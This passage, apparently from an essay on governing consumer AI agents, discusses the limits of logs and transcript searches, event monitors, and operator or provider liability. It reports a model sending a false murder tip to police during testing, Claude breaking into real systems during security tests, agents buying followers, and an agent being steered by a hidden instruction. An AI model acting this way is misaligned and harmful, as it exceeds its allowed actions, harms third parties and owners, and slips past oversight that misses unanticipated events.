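But logs can't help prevent harm unless someone reads them in time. Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later. Few organisations are better equipped to search such records, and an ordinary owner would probably never have looked.

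Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic had Claude review these because a person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 19,000 eight-hour days.

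Software can monitor a consumer agent for a few kinds of event, such as the first payment to a new recipient or a sudden rise in the number of posts, and ask the owner about them at once. This is better than having someone read the whole log, which is impractical and undesirable because the log may include the owner's email and bank statements. Few people would have thought to include a murder tip among the events, however, and software can only watch for what somebody has anticipated.

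### Making the operator pay

Holding operators liable for what their agents do, including actions they never requested, would give them a reason to set spending limits and read logs. They could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that the agent chose the method.

It would also fall mostly on the wrong people, because the candle-maker uses her own name and is easier to find than someone who runs 100 disposable accounts under other people's identities. In the earlier example, such a farmer makes $35 a day, or $12,775 a year. With a 1% chance of being identified each year, the penalty would have to reach about $1.28 million before farming stopped paying. A court could hardly impose that on the candle-maker for the same conduct, and most farmers couldn't pay it. If a stranger had directed her agent through a hidden instruction, it would be hard to justify penalising her at all.

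The model's provider could share the liability, since it can change how the agent behaves and its customers mostly can't. After the false tip, the Philadelphia police demanded safeguards from technology companies. But making providers liable would give operators who want to avoid scrutiny another reason to run a downloaded model, which no provider supervises.

Payers can hold an agent's owner liable on a small scale without going to court. A platform that delays payouts by 90 days can cancel them if the agent turns out to have bought its followers. The candle-maker would lose at most $45, a tolerable penalty for a mistake, and she would have a reason to ask her agent how it gained 500 followers.
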